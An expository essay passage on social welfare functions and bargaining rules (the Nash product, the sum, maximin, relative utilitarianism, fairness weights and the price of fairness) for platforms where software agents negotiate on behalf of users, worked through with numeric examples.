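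The Nash product breaks Arrow's condition because it always compares two plans using a third option, no deal, as the baseline. Without lotteries, X and Y tie at a product of 4, but if Ana's no-deal utility rose from 0 to 1, X would win by 3 to 2, even though both plans would give everyone the same utility as before. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) makes this dependence explicit in extending the product from bargaining to ranking the states of a whole society. Its basic assumption is that there is a distinguished option, the origin, which is one of the worst states for everyone.

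The Nash product needs a zero tied to a particular outcome that both agents can identify, not just a zero that the users share. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that a shared zero with separate units adds no usable information unless something fixes the zero. For example, suppose we double Ben's numbers, add 1 to both users' numbers, and then halve Ben's. Each step preserves the shared zero, but together they raise Ana's numbers by 1 and Ben's by only ½.

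Even the Nash product involves a small comparison between people, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out in their 2002 survey. It sets each user's utility from no deal to zero, which treats no deal as the same starting point for both users, even if it would ruin one and barely inconvenience the other.

The 1977 paper compares the sum and maximin using axioms that include Arrow's pairwise condition, respect for unanimous preferences, and a requirement that people's names not matter. If gains are comparable between people but levels are not, the sum is the only rule that satisfies the axioms. When only levels are comparable, adding two mild axioms leaves only leximin. The sum also satisfies those two axioms, so the difference between the rules comes entirely from the kind of comparison allowed.

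Comparable levels means that an observer can rank all the users' situations together from worst to best, without saying how far apart they are. In the two-plan example, the order is Ben under X, then both users under Y, then Ana under X. Changing Ana's 4 to 2.5 preserves that order. Leximin still chooses Y, but the sum switches from X to Y because X's total drops to 3.5.

In a negotiation, maximin doesn't need less information than the sum. Bargaining theorists apply maximin to gains over no deal, so the platform has to know which user has gained less, which it can't infer from knowing who is worse off. Changing Ana's 4 to 2.5 also changes her preferences between gambles, so a platform that allows lotteries needs a common unit for maximin, as it does for the sum. For maximin, it needs the no-deal values as well. D'Aspremont and Gevers thought it an illusion that leximin saves on information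 once any comparison between people is allowed.

Even when users' utilities share a unit and a zero, the choice of rule is limited. Roberts considers a rule that ranks (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. Halving all the numbers and adding 5 gives (10, 10) and (9, 12), while doubling them and subtracting 10 gives (10, 10) and (6, 18). Neither change affects comparisons of levels or gains, so if only those comparisons count, the rule must rank all four outcomes as equally good. It can't penalize inequality more strongly as inequality grows, because the size of the gap depends on the unit.

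### Rescaling every report to run from 0 to 1

If the reports don't share a unit, a platform can impose one with relative utilitarianism, which rescales each user's reports before adding them. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived it as the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened Arrow axioms. They argue that Arrow's pairwise condition must be weakened if comparisons between people are to be based on their preferences, because evidence that someone strongly prefers one option to another must come from how they rank both against other options. Their main change was to drop the part of the condition that makes the group's ranking insensitive to the strength of preferences.

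Peitler (2024), in *Ethical Concerns in Economics*, uses an example from the economist Pearce that shows why this is attractive. Four of five children prefer option x, which gives each of them 1,001 toys, to option y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth child has a fatal illness that only y would cure. A rule that uses only the rankings of x and y counts four votes for x and one for y. Once the list also includes outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy makes almost no difference on their scales, while the difference between x and y covers nearly all of the fifth child's scale.

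The rule ranks Ana's and Ben's plans equally because it measures strength of preference as a share of each person's range. Moving from Y to X raises Ana by half of her range and lowers Ben by half of his. Karni and Weymark derive the rule from Harsanyi's axioms and a requirement to be impartial between two people whose preferences conflict with equal strength. Someone who accepts this measure of strength should regard the tie as correct.

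The scores also depend on which options are on the list. Add a plan that nobody wants, worth −4 to Ana and −1 to Ben. Ana's range is now 8 and Ben's is 3, so a unit of Ben's utility counts for more than twice as much as a unit of Ana's, and Y wins by 1.75 to about 1.67. If the unwanted plan is worth −1 to Ana and −4 to Ben instead, X wins. Arrow objected to the rule on these grounds. A platform can prevent this by listing only agreements that leave nobody below no deal, but adding a very good option has a similar effect. Let plan W give Ben 2.5 and Ana nothing. Ben's range grows from 2 to 2.5, each unit of his utility counts for less, and X wins by 1.4 to 1.3. Ben has lost because his agent put his favourite plan on the list. (The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule responds to W in the opposite way and raises Ben's expected utility from 1.5 to about 1.67, because it treats his best possible gain as the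 basis of a claim.)

Peitler, in a chapter written with Karl Schlag, separates two versions of the rule. One rescales utilities to the available options, and the other to every option that could arise in the setting. The wider version ranks options the same way whatever else is available, but somebody has to decide what counts as possible, and the agents have to report utilities for outcomes that nobody is proposing. d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that Arrow's objection is much weaker if there is a worst imaginable outcome for everyone. Using that outcome as a baseline may suit a government comparing policies. In a negotiation over a used laptop, it would mean measuring the difference between two prices against the worst thing that could ever happen to the buyer, and even a small error in that measurement could exceed the difference.

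Both versions treat everyone's range as equally important. If Ana is negotiating over her home and Ben over a delivery slot, each still gets a scale from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection to comparing people by how far they are from their own best outcome. Under that comparison, someone content with cheap food and someone satisfied only by caviar count as equally well off when each gets what they want, which may be unfair to the person with modest tastes.

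### Money and points

Agents can instead report the most their users would pay for each outcome. Money gives the platform a common unit and lets users compensate each other. If the numbers in the two-plan example are dollars, moving from Y to X is worth $2 to Ana and costs Ben $1. If they choose X and Ana pays Ben $1.50, each ends up with $2.50, which is better for both than Y.

*Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (Endriss, Maudet and colleagues, 2006) studies this in a model of software agents that exchange indivisible resources and never accept a deal that makes them worse off. With side payments, the agents can negotiate until they reach the allocation with the largest total utility. This works as it did for Ana and Ben, because whenever a deal would raise the total, the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Without side payments, the agents are guaranteed only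 a Pareto-efficient allocation. Reaching the best allocation may take deals that involve many agents and resources at once.

Amounts of money serve as utilities only for a user who would be indifferent between $50 for certain and an even chance of $100. That is roughly true of a large company buying office chairs, but not of a tenant looking for an apartment. Richer users also count for more, because they can pay more for the same thing. Peitler proves that the ranking of outcomes can also depend on which good serves as money. In an example like the one in the proof, Ana would pay $3 for an hour of computing time and Ben would pay 50 cents. One option gives Ana an hour and the other gives Ben $2. Measured in dollars, Ana's option is worth 3 and Ben's is worth 2. Measured in hours of computing time, Ana's is worth 1 and Ben's is worth 4. The conflict would disappear if both users could trade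 hours for dollars at one market price, so money is a more convincing unit for goods that have a market.

A fixed budget of points avoids some of the trouble with money, since every agent gets the same number, say 100, to spread over the possible agreements. Ana's agent would put about 67 points on X and 33 on Y, and Ben's would do the reverse, so the sum ties again. But the result can depend on how the platform lists the agreements. Suppose it lists Y twice, once with Monday delivery and once with Tuesday delivery, and neither user cares about the day. Ana's points become 50 for X and 25 for each version of Y, and Ben's become 20 and 40. X now wins by 70 to 65. If the platform lists X twice instead, Y wins by the same margin. This problem goes away if agents spread their points over separate issues, such as price, date and warranty, and an agreement's value to a user is the total for the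 issues that user wins. Winning everything is then worth 100 to each user and winning nothing is worth 0, which amounts to relative utilitarianism, except that the outcome at the top of each scale may be unreachable.

### Where the Nash product breaks down

The Nash product needs none of these repairs, but it does need a disagreement point, and some negotiations don't have a clear one. A buyer who walks away may or may not find another seller, and a dispute that fails to settle may go to court or be dropped.

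A platform that doesn't know the disagreement point can pick a zero by convention, but that choice then strongly affects which proposal the Nash product favours. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) compared people's reactions to the sum and the product. They had to set the zero by design, and allowed no outcome below 1. In one of their scenarios, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $51 for each of three equal groups. A rival proposal cuts it by $101 for two groups and by $1 for the third. The sum favours the rival and the product favours the even cut. Adding 100 to every figure doesn't change the differences between the proposals, but the product then favours the rival, by about 4.1 million to 3.4 million.

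This happens because the product weighs percentage changes. When everybody's numbers are large, a given number of units is nearly the same percentage for each person, so the product behaves like the sum. When somebody's gain is close to zero, even a tiny change is a huge percentage. Ng (1981), in *On the Acceptable Form of Social Welfare Functions*, objected to the product because a barely perceptible change for a person with very low welfare could outweigh huge changes for everyone else. For example, raising Ben's gain from 0.01 to 0.02 would justify cutting Ana's from 1,000 to 501. This is as much a practical problem as a moral one for a platform working from rough estimates, since an error of 0.01 in Ben's no-deal value would have the same effect.

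The Nash product has a different problem when no agreement helps everybody. Carol joins Ana and Ben in a negotiation whose outcome makes no difference to her. Her gain is 0 under every plan, so every product is 0 and the formula ranks all plans equally. As d'Aspremont and Gevers note in their survey, the product's definition doesn't cover options that leave somebody no better off than the status quo. The platform can leave Carol out of the calculation, but that requires an extra rule. The sum needs no such rule. Maximin ties at 0, and leximin breaks the tie using Ana's and Ben's gains.

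The Nash product fails when every possible outcome leaves the parties worse off than they are today, as when two neighbours must pay for a broken wall. If one settlement costs each neighbour 2 and another costs each of them 10, the products are 4 and 100, so maximising the product picks the settlement that is worse for both. Minimising the product fails too, because it favours putting the whole cost on one neighbour, which gives a product of 0. The sum and maximin still work, since the sum minimises the total cost and maximin minimises the largest individual cost. The product becomes usable again if failing to agree would lead to something worse, such as a court case that costs each neighbour 12, because the platform can then count gains from that outcome. The result will depend on how bad the court case would be for each neighbour.

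The Nash product also has trouble with indivisible options if lotteries are unavailable. When a prize worth 10 to either Ana or Ben must go to one of them, with no coin toss or payment, both allocations have a product of 0, the same as throwing the prize away. A fair coin toss would give each an expected utility of 5 and raise the product to 25. With several items to divide, the problem is usually milder, but ties like the one between X and Y remain, and a small error in anyone's report decides them.

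### When agents report only rankings

Many users will tell an agent how they rank apartments, but not how much more they like one than another. A platform can use these rankings to discard any option that everybody ranks below the same alternative, and to find the agreements that everybody prefers to no deal. Arrow's theorem applies to the choice among the remaining agreements.

Voting rules do produce an answer, but they use only ranks, which don't show how large a loss is. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point for every option that a voter ranks below it. d'Aspremont and Gevers test it on three selfish people with equal claims to a cake, where every available division gives the first person less than a third and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Both Borda and majority voting favor whichever division gives the first person less, because the other two gain.

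Computer scientists use the term "distortion" for how much total utility a rule can lose because it has only rankings. They divide the largest possible total utility by the total, or expected total, that the rule achieves, and take the worst case over all utilities that fit the rankings. Suppose Ana ranks X first, Ben ranks Y first and both rank no deal last. If the platform picks X, the distortion has no upper limit, because Ben's utility from Y could be any number of times larger than the total from X. If the platform tosses a fair coin, the expected total is the average of the two plans' totals. Neither plan is worse than no deal for Ana or Ben, so if no deal counts as zero utility, that average is at least half of the larger total and the distortion is at most 2.

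These figures improve with assumptions about the hidden utilities. If each user's true utilities run from 0 for no deal to 1 for the favourite plan, picking X achieves at least half of the best total, and the coin achieves at least three quarters. But the whole calculation assumes that Ana's and Ben's true utilities can be added. Distortion measures how far a platform may fall short of the largest sum because it lacks the numbers, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that the sum is meaningful.

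Rankings of gambles are much more informative than rankings of outcomes. An agent can ask Ana whether she would rather have Y for certain or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of X and a 40 percent chance of no deal. If she prefers the gamble, the agent lowers the chance of X and asks again. Five such questions, each halving the remaining range, locate her point of indifference to within about three percentage points. That is enough for a good approximation to the Nash product, which doesn't require comparing Ana's unit with Ben's.

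The table shows which rules a platform can compute from each kind of report. It assumes that users can refuse any agreement worse for them than no deal, and that the list of options for relative utilitarianism is complete.

| What agents report | Sum | Nash product | Maximin | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of outcomes | no | no | no | no | no |
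| One ranking of all users' situations, from worst off to best off | no | no | on levels only, without lotteries | no | no |
| Utilities in separate units, without the no-deal value | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Utilities in separate units, with the no-deal value | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Utilities in a common unit, without the no-deal value | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Utilities in a common unit, with the no-deal value | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

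## Fairness weights and degrees of concern for the worse off

People use "fairness weighting" for two different adjustments. A platform can give particular users more weight, perhaps because they stand for more people or have a stronger claim. It can also decide how much more a gain should count when it goes to someone who has gained little. This second adjustment depends only on the size of each user's gain, not on who the user is.

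### Weights on particular users

If Ana has weight w, between 0 and 1, and Ben has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum picks the agreement with the largest w × u₁ + (1 − w) × u₂. The weighted Nash product raises each person's gain to the power of their weight, so it picks the agreement with the largest g₁^w × g₂^(1 − w), where g₁ and g₂ are the gains. With equal weights, both rules pick the same agreements as their unweighted versions.

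In the two-plan example, where p is the probability of X, Ana's gain is 2 + 2p and Ben's is 2 − p. As p rises, Ana's gain grows at a proportional rate of 2/(2 + 2p) and Ben's shrinks at 1/(2 − p). If Ana's weight is w and Ben's is 1 − w, the weighted product peaks where w × 2/(2 + 2p) equals (1 − w) × 1/(2 − p), which gives p = 3w − 1. A weight of 1/3 on Ana therefore gives plan Y, 1/2 gives the fair coin and 2/3 gives plan X. Below 1/3 the choice stays at Y, and above 2/3 it stays at X. The weighted sum instead jumps from Y to X as w passes 1/3.

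The difference is starker when Ana and Ben divide $100 and each values money at a constant rate. With a weight of 2/3 on Ana, the weighted product gives her $66.67, while the weighted sum gives her all $100. The weighted sum would still give her all of it if her weight were only 0.51.

Doubling all of Ben's utilities has the same effect on the weighted sum as doubling his weight, so the weights are meaningful only if Ana's and Ben's utilities share a unit. The weighted product avoids this problem because it is scale invariant. It satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry.

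### Where weights could come from

The simplest weight is the number of people in each group. Moore and colleagues use it in both the sum and the product, so a cut in waiting times for 200 patients counts twice as much as the same cut for 100.

A second source of weights is entitlement. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) traces this principle to Aristotle, who held that people should receive resources in proportion to their existing claims, as shareholders do when they split profits. If Ben did two thirds of the work behind a deal, a platform could give him two thirds of the weight, and the weighted Nash product would pick Y. The platform should first check that it isn't counting his claim twice. If Ben could keep the proceeds of his work without a deal, his no-deal utility already reflects that claim.

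Need is harder to handle, because the unweighted product tends to disadvantage the needier user. Suppose Ben will lose his apartment if there is no deal, which puts his no-deal utility at −1 instead of 0. Every agreement now counts as a larger gain for him, so maximizing the product selects X, the plan he likes less, instead of the fair coin. A weight of 5/8 on Ben would restore the fair coin. But someone has to judge how needy he is, and utilities in separate units provide no evidence of that.

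Economists often read the weights as bargaining power. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, quotes the economist Ken Binmore's view that such power comes from the strategic advantages, such as patience, that circumstances give each side. These weights may predict the deal that users would reach by themselves, and a platform might need them to stop a strong user from leaving, but they don't make the deal fair.

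A platform that adds up what users would pay can implicitly give richer users more weight. If an extra dollar matters four times as much to Ben as to Ana, who is richer, the sum gives Ana's interests four times the weight of Ben's. The Nash product avoids this as long as each user's utility rises in proportion to money over the range at stake, because measuring gains in dollars then doesn't change which option has the highest product.

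Weighting everyone equally is also a choice. In *GTALIGN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to maximise the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's. They scored the model's "welfare" on answer quality, brevity and how well it reasoned about the game between itself and the user. The formula gives that score the same weight as the user's welfare, which a user might well dispute.

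### One agent for many people, or many agents for one

In 1977 Harsanyi pointed out that people can lose by bargaining as a group. Suppose three users, who each value money at a constant rate, must all agree on how to divide a sum or get nothing. The Nash product gives each of them a third. If two of them bargain as one party through a single agent, the rule gives each party half. The pair's combined share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and the third user gains the difference. Economists call this the joint-bargaining paradox. One explanation, which Vidal-Puga takes up, is that the pair have exchanged two "rights to talk" for one.

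In *A Focal-Point Solution for Bargaining Problems with Coalition Structure*, Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues derive a rule with this property from three axioms. Two are standard: scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The third applies when groups divide a fixed amount, and requires that every group get the same total and that its members share that total equally. The only rule satisfying all three is a weighted Nash product in which each member of a group of c people has a weight proportional to 1/c. If nine tenants negotiate as a group with one landlord over a fixed sum, each tenant gets 1/18 of it, compared with 1/10 if they had negotiated separately.

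A platform could weight groups by size instead. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives from axioms a range of rules in which a group's bargaining power is proportional to its headcount raised to a fixed exponent. An exponent of 0 treats groups equally and gives the nine tenants half of the money. An exponent of 1 treats people equally and gives the tenants nine tenths, while an exponent of 1/2 gives them three quarters. Neither extreme seems right in every case, because with an exponent of 0 every tenant who joins the association makes the others poorer, and with an exponent of 1 the landlord's share shrinks merely because there are more tenants.

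Vidal-Puga also reaches the headcount answer, using a model in which the parties take turns making offers. When a group's chance of having its proposal put to the others rises in proportion to its size, people who merge keep their combined chance of making a proposal. In a three-person example where each of the two partners had lost 1/96 of a unit by merging, each now gains 3/96. In the 2012 version of the paper, Vidal-Puga finds that the paradox disappears for all "convex" games, those in which a person adds at least as much to a large group as to a small one.

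The paradox also requires the group to act as one. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, in *Bargaining and membership*, let members choose whether to stay or to bargain alone. If three users have merged against one outsider, each gets 1/6 of a fixed sum, but the first to leave gets 1/3. The remaining two then have the same reason to split. Imai, in *Coalitional Effect in a Pure Bargaining Problem*, shows that a contract can reverse the paradox. In one example, two of three users have utilities equal to the square root of their money, and the third values money at a constant rate. The two get a total of 1/2 if they bargain separately and 1/3 if they use a single representative. But if they keep their separate turns to make offers and sign a contract that pays one of them in proportion to the square of their joint total, that person will bargain as hard as the third user, and the pair's total rises to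 2/3.

Most people expect groups to be stronger than individuals, and they are often right. Imai suggests they are usually thinking of negotiations where some parties can do without the others. If tenants can withhold their rent together, the landlord is worse off when negotiations fail, which improves the tenants' terms under the Nash product whatever their weight.

The same arithmetic gives a user a reason to send extra agents. If Ana sends two agents that report identical utilities, and the platform treats them as two users, the product becomes (2 + 2p)² × (2 − p). This is largest at p = 1, so Ana gets X instead of a coin toss. If only Ben sends two, the product rule selects Y, while X and Y tie under the sum. If he sends three, the sum rule selects Y as well. The copies don't affect maximin, since listing a gain twice doesn't change the smallest gain.

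Maximin loses this protection if the extra agents pose as separate people. When three agents secretly working for Ana and one working for Ben divide $100, both maximin and the Nash product give each agent $25, so Ana gets $75.

A platform can prevent this by fixing a weight for each user and dividing it among that user's agents. Bergantiños and colleagues derived this rule for the Nash product, where it keeps Ana from profiting and also leaves the nine tenants with half. To divide the weights correctly, the platform has to know whether two agents act for one user or for two, and it can't learn that from the utilities they report.

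### Weights that shift when users disagree about the facts

So far each user's weight has stayed fixed, and users have agreed on how likely each outcome is. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) show that when an agent serves two users over time and the users hold different beliefs about what it will encounter, an efficient policy generally can't use fixed weights.

In their example, Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake for them. Each values half of the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 percent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Suppose the robot gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Under this policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 from an even split.

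A robot that maximised a weighted sum with fixed weights could not follow this policy. Once it had seen the cake, the colour would not affect its calculation, and with equal weights it would cut the cake in half.

Critch and Russell's theorem replaces the fixed weight with a product of two numbers: the user's starting weight and the probability, under the user's beliefs, of what the agent has since observed. The agent also uses each user's own beliefs to estimate how good an action is for that user. If Alice and Bob start with weights of 1/2 and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.45 and Bob's 0.05. Giving her the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, and splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10. When users share the same beliefs, their weights shrink by the same factor, and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum.

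Small disagreements add up over a long relationship. If one user gave a 60 percent chance to each of ten events that then happened, and the other gave each 50 percent, the first user's relative weight would rise about sixfold.

The theorem assumes that the users know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that they stick to the policy after the bets have been settled, though Bob has good reason to object once he sees a red cake. A deeper worry is whether the users should want this kind of efficiency. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the bet, a total of 54, but it always produces a total of 30, while an even split always produces 40. They both welcome the bet only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the colour. The sum, the product and maximin would all choose the bet if a platform applied them beforehand to the utilities Alice and Bob expect, but would all choose the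 even split if it applied them to the final utilities.

A contract that pays more to the company whose forecast comes true seems reasonable when two companies have studied a market and still disagree about next year's demand. It is much less attractive when one user is badly informed, and an agent that cared about that user would do better to correct the mistake.

### How much inequality counts

The second kind of adjustment is a single number, a, that sets how strongly the rule favours small gains. The platform raises each user's gain to the power 1 − a, divides by 1 − a, and picks the agreement with the largest total:

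g₁^(1 − a)/(1 − a) + g₂^(1 − a)/(1 − a)

At a = 0 the formula is the ordinary sum. At a = 1 it would divide by zero, so the rule instead maximises the sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is the same as maximising their product. As a grows without limit, the choice approaches maximin. When a is above 1, the power is negative, so larger gains give smaller numbers, and dividing by 1 − a, which is also negative, restores the right order. Moore and colleagues credit the family to the economist Hervé Moulin, and network engineers have used a similar one to share out capacity.

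A small addition to a gain of g counts in proportion to 1/g^a. If Ben has gained half as much as Ana, an extra unit for him counts the same as one for her at a = 0, twice as much at a = 1 and four times as much at a = 2. Moving from X towards Y means Ana loses two units for every unit Ben gains, so the best lottery is the one where an extra unit for Ben counts twice as much as one for Ana. That happens when Ana's gain is 2^(1/a) times Ben's, if a lottery can reach that ratio.

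| a | Probability of X | Ana's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 2.49 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 2.19 | 1.91 |
| no limit (maximin) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At a = 0.5, the rule picks X with certainty, so a mild concern for inequality changes nothing here. Even at a = 5, it has some chance of picking X.

Only a = 1 is scale invariant. If Ben's agent multiplies all its numbers by 4, his term in the total is multiplied by 4^(1 − a), which acts as a new weight on Ben. At a = 0.5 his weight doubles, and the choice switches from X to Y. At a = 2 it drops to a quarter, and the probability of X rises from 0.24 to 0.76. At a = 1 the change only adds a constant to the total, so the choice stays the same. A platform that can't compare users' units is therefore limited to a = 1, though it can still give users different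 weights in the product.

When both adjustments are in use, it matters whether the weight multiplies or divides each gain. Moore and colleagues multiply each group's gain by the group's size before taking the minimum. If Ben's group doubled in size, their version of maximin would treat its members as better off and choose the fair coin instead of Y, which lowers Ben's gain from 2 to 1.5. Their scenarios used groups of equal size, so this didn't affect their results. Dividing each gain by the user's weight avoids the problem. If Ben has twice Ana's weight, he then has a claim to twice her gain, and the rule still chooses Y.

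### The price of fairness

Airline delays cost US carriers an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had worked out how to schedule flights to minimise the total cost, but the authorities did not adopt most of these proposals. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to concerns about fairness, because some airlines would have been worse off. They asked how much total utility can be lost by choosing a fairer rule, and defined the price of fairness as this loss as a percentage of the largest possible total.

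The bounds on each rule's loss of total utility depend only on the number of users. For n users, the Nash product loses at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n of the total, which is 8.6 percent for two users and 46.8 percent for ten. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers these bounds slightly, to losses that do occur in some cases. For maximin, the largest loss is 1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

| Users | Largest loss under the Nash product | Largest loss under maximin |
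|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.7% | 66.9% |

A network example from Bertsimas and colleagues shows why the share of the total lost to fairness rises with the number of users. Five users send data along a chain of three links, each with a capacity of 1. Three users need one link each, and the other two need all three. The sum gives each short route its whole link and the long routes nothing, for a total of 3. Maximin gives everyone 1/3, for a total of 1⅔, which is 44.4 percent lower than under the sum. The product gives 0.6 to each short route and 0.2 to each long one, which lowers the total by about 27 percent from the same baseline. Serving a user on a long route takes capacity from three others, and larger groups can have more such conflicts.

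These limits hold only if the platform knows everyone's true utilities, failing to reach a deal is worth 0 to every user, and each user's largest possible gain is the same. They do not involve Bergantiños-style weights. Bertsimas and colleagues rescale utilities to make the largest gains equal, so for two users their version of maximin is the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule.

They also assume that lotteries are available. Without lotteries, two users might have to choose between an option that gives one of them a gain of 1 and the other nothing, and an option that gives each a gain of 0.01. The Nash product and maximin both select the second option, which reduces the total gain by 98 percent.

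Ana's and Ben's largest possible gains are 4 and 2, so the limits in the table don't cover them. The fair coin gives a total of 4.5 instead of 5, a loss of 10 percent, and plan Y loses 20 percent. For these maxima, the formula in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* gives a maximum loss of 25 percent for the product. The loss is that large when one plan gives Ana 4 and Ben nothing, and the other gives Ben 2 and Ana nothing. The product then selects a fair coin toss between the plans, for an expected total of 3 instead of 4. Maximin without rescaling gives each user 1⅓, which loses a third of the possible total.

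These percentages all use the largest total as the standard, which a supporter of maximin would reject. If the standard is the smallest gain, the sum is the rule that falls short. When it picks X over Y, Ben gets half of what he could have had, and in the network the two users on the long routes get nothing.

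## Which rule agents carry out when they bargain without a referee

When two agents bargain for their users, neither applies a formula, but they may still reach the deal a formula would pick. Without money, there is no reason to expect that formula to be the sum or maximin, because the choices of both depend on the units used to measure each user's utility. Changing Ana's unit doesn't change her agent's reasons to accept or refuse an offer, so the deal the agents reach can't depend on it. Serrano (2004), in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003*, draws this conclusion for maximin, arguing that a procedure that led self-interested bargainers to the maximin deal would need new rules whenever somebody rescaled the utilities.

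### Taking turns to make offers

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players dividing a pie. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes the next offer. They can go on forever, but delay leaves both worse off. Suppose that in the two-plan example every refusal reduces the value of any later deal by 10 percent for each user.

An agent should accept an offer if it is at least as good as refusing and making its own offer in the next round. The agent making the offer therefore gives the other side exactly that much and keeps the rest. Let p be the probability of X that Ana's agent offers and q the probability that Ben's agent offers. Each offer leaves the other user indifferent between accepting and waiting:

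- For Ben, 2 − p = 0.9 × (2 − q).
- For Ana, 2 + 2q = 0.9 × (2 + 2p).

| Who makes the first offer | Probability of X | Ana's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent | 0.58 | 3.16 | 1.42 | 4.49 |
| Ben's agent | 0.42 | 2.84 | 1.58 | 4.49 |

The other agent accepts the first offer. This is the only possible outcome if neither agent believes threats the other would have no reason to carry out.

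The two products are equal because going from the first row to the second multiplies Ana's gain by 0.9 and divides Ben's by 0.9. As the probability of X rises from 0 to 1, the product climbs to a single peak and then falls, so the two offers lie on opposite sides of the peak. If a refusal reduces the gains by only 1 percent, the offers move to 0.508 and 0.492. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) proved in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that as this reduction shrinks towards zero, the outcome approaches the one that maximises the Nash product. Software agents can exchange offers in seconds, so for most deals one more round reduces the gains very little and it hardly matters who goes first.

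Relative patience still matters, however short the rounds are. If the users lose value from delay at different rates, the outcome approaches the one that maximizes a weighted Nash product, in which each user's weight is inversely proportional to their rate of loss. If Ben loses value twice as fast as Ana, her weight is 2/3 and the agents settle on X, whereas they settle on Y if she loses value twice as fast as he does. Few people would consider this a fair way to weight users' interests, since a tenant who has to move by Friday gets worse terms than one who can wait.

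The Nash result also depends heavily on delay taking a share of the deal's value from users, rather than a fixed amount. Rubinstein also considered players who lose a fixed amount per round, and proved that the player who makes the first offer gets the whole pie if that player's loss per round is lower. In that case, a user whose agent ran on a slightly cheaper language model could win everything, though this is unlikely in practice.

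Binmore and his co-authors also studied bargainers who don't mind waiting but face a small risk, after each refusal, that the talks will collapse. The outcome again approaches the plan that maximizes the Nash product, but the disagreement point can be different. Suppose Ben could get 1 from somebody else. If he would take that offer after a collapse, his gain is 1 − p, and the product (2 + 2p)(1 − p) is largest at p = 0, so he gets plan Y. If delay is the only drawback to refusing and Ben can leave whenever he likes, the outside offer doesn't help him, because he expects about 1.5 by staying. In that case, a platform that used the offer as his disagreement point would give him more than he could have won by haggling.

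The most demanding assumption is that each agent knows both users' utilities and how much they lose from delay. Ana's agent needs these numbers to work out the least that Ben's agent will accept. Without them, it can't tell whether a refusal is a bluff or the offer really is too low, and both sides may gain by holding out. Real agents know at most their own user's numbers. The theorem is therefore a benchmark for well-informed negotiators, but a weak forecast of how two language models will bargain when they haven't dealt with each other before.

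The prediction can fail even with full information. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* considers players whose payoffs in each round without a deal depend on what they do in that round, as when a union decides every week whether to strike. If the players are patient enough, there can be many equilibria, some with waste or long delays. Serrano notes that many divisions are also possible when three or more players each have a veto. Krishna and Serrano restored a single prediction by letting a player who likes an offer take it and leave while the others keep bargaining.

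### Other procedures

Nash had used a simpler procedure, in which both sides name their demands at the same time. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and nothing otherwise. Almost any division can be stable in this game, because each side's best reply to the other's demand is to ask for whatever is left. Nash then made the players slightly unsure how much there was to divide. As Serrano explains, each player weighs the proportional gain from asking for a little more against the added risk that the demands won't be compatible. Both face the same added risk, so they stop where their proportional gains are equal. As the uncertainty disappears, that point approaches the division with the largest Nash product.

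Moulin designed a procedure that leads to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule instead. Each agent bids a probability, and the higher bidder makes an offer. If the other agent refuses, the winning bid is the probability that it can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it doesn't get that chance, there is no deal. Bidding high therefore helps an agent win the right to make the first offer, but it also raises the other agent's chance of making the final one.

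In the version of the two-plan example where X is worth 1.4 to Ben, both agents bid 0.8125. If Ana's agent goes first, Ben could refuse and have a 0.8125 chance of getting 2, which is worth 1.625. Her agent offers him exactly that, and she gets 3.25. Agents that took turns with very short delays would settle on X, which gives Ana 4 and Ben 1.4. The protocol determines which rule's agreement the same two selfish agents reach, so whoever designs it is choosing a rule, perhaps without noticing.

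### Trading until nobody wants another deal

When many agents trade many items, the result depends on which deals they accept. Endriss and colleagues compare two tests agents could apply to each deal.

Under the first, which is selfish, agents accept a deal only if everyone involved is better off after side payments. Suitable payments exist exactly when the deal raises total utility, and there are only finitely many ways to allocate the items, so trading must eventually stop. It can't stop below the largest possible total, because moving straight to the best allocation would still be a profitable deal. Trading therefore reaches that total whatever order the deals are made in.

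However, the move to the best allocation may have to happen in one step. In one example, an agent owns two items that are worth 7 to it together but only 2 and 3 separately. A second agent values the pair at 8 and either item alone at 3. Both profit if the second agent buys the pair for 7.50. The owner cannot profitably sell the items one at a time, because it would lose at least 4 by giving up either item first, while the buyer would gain only 3.

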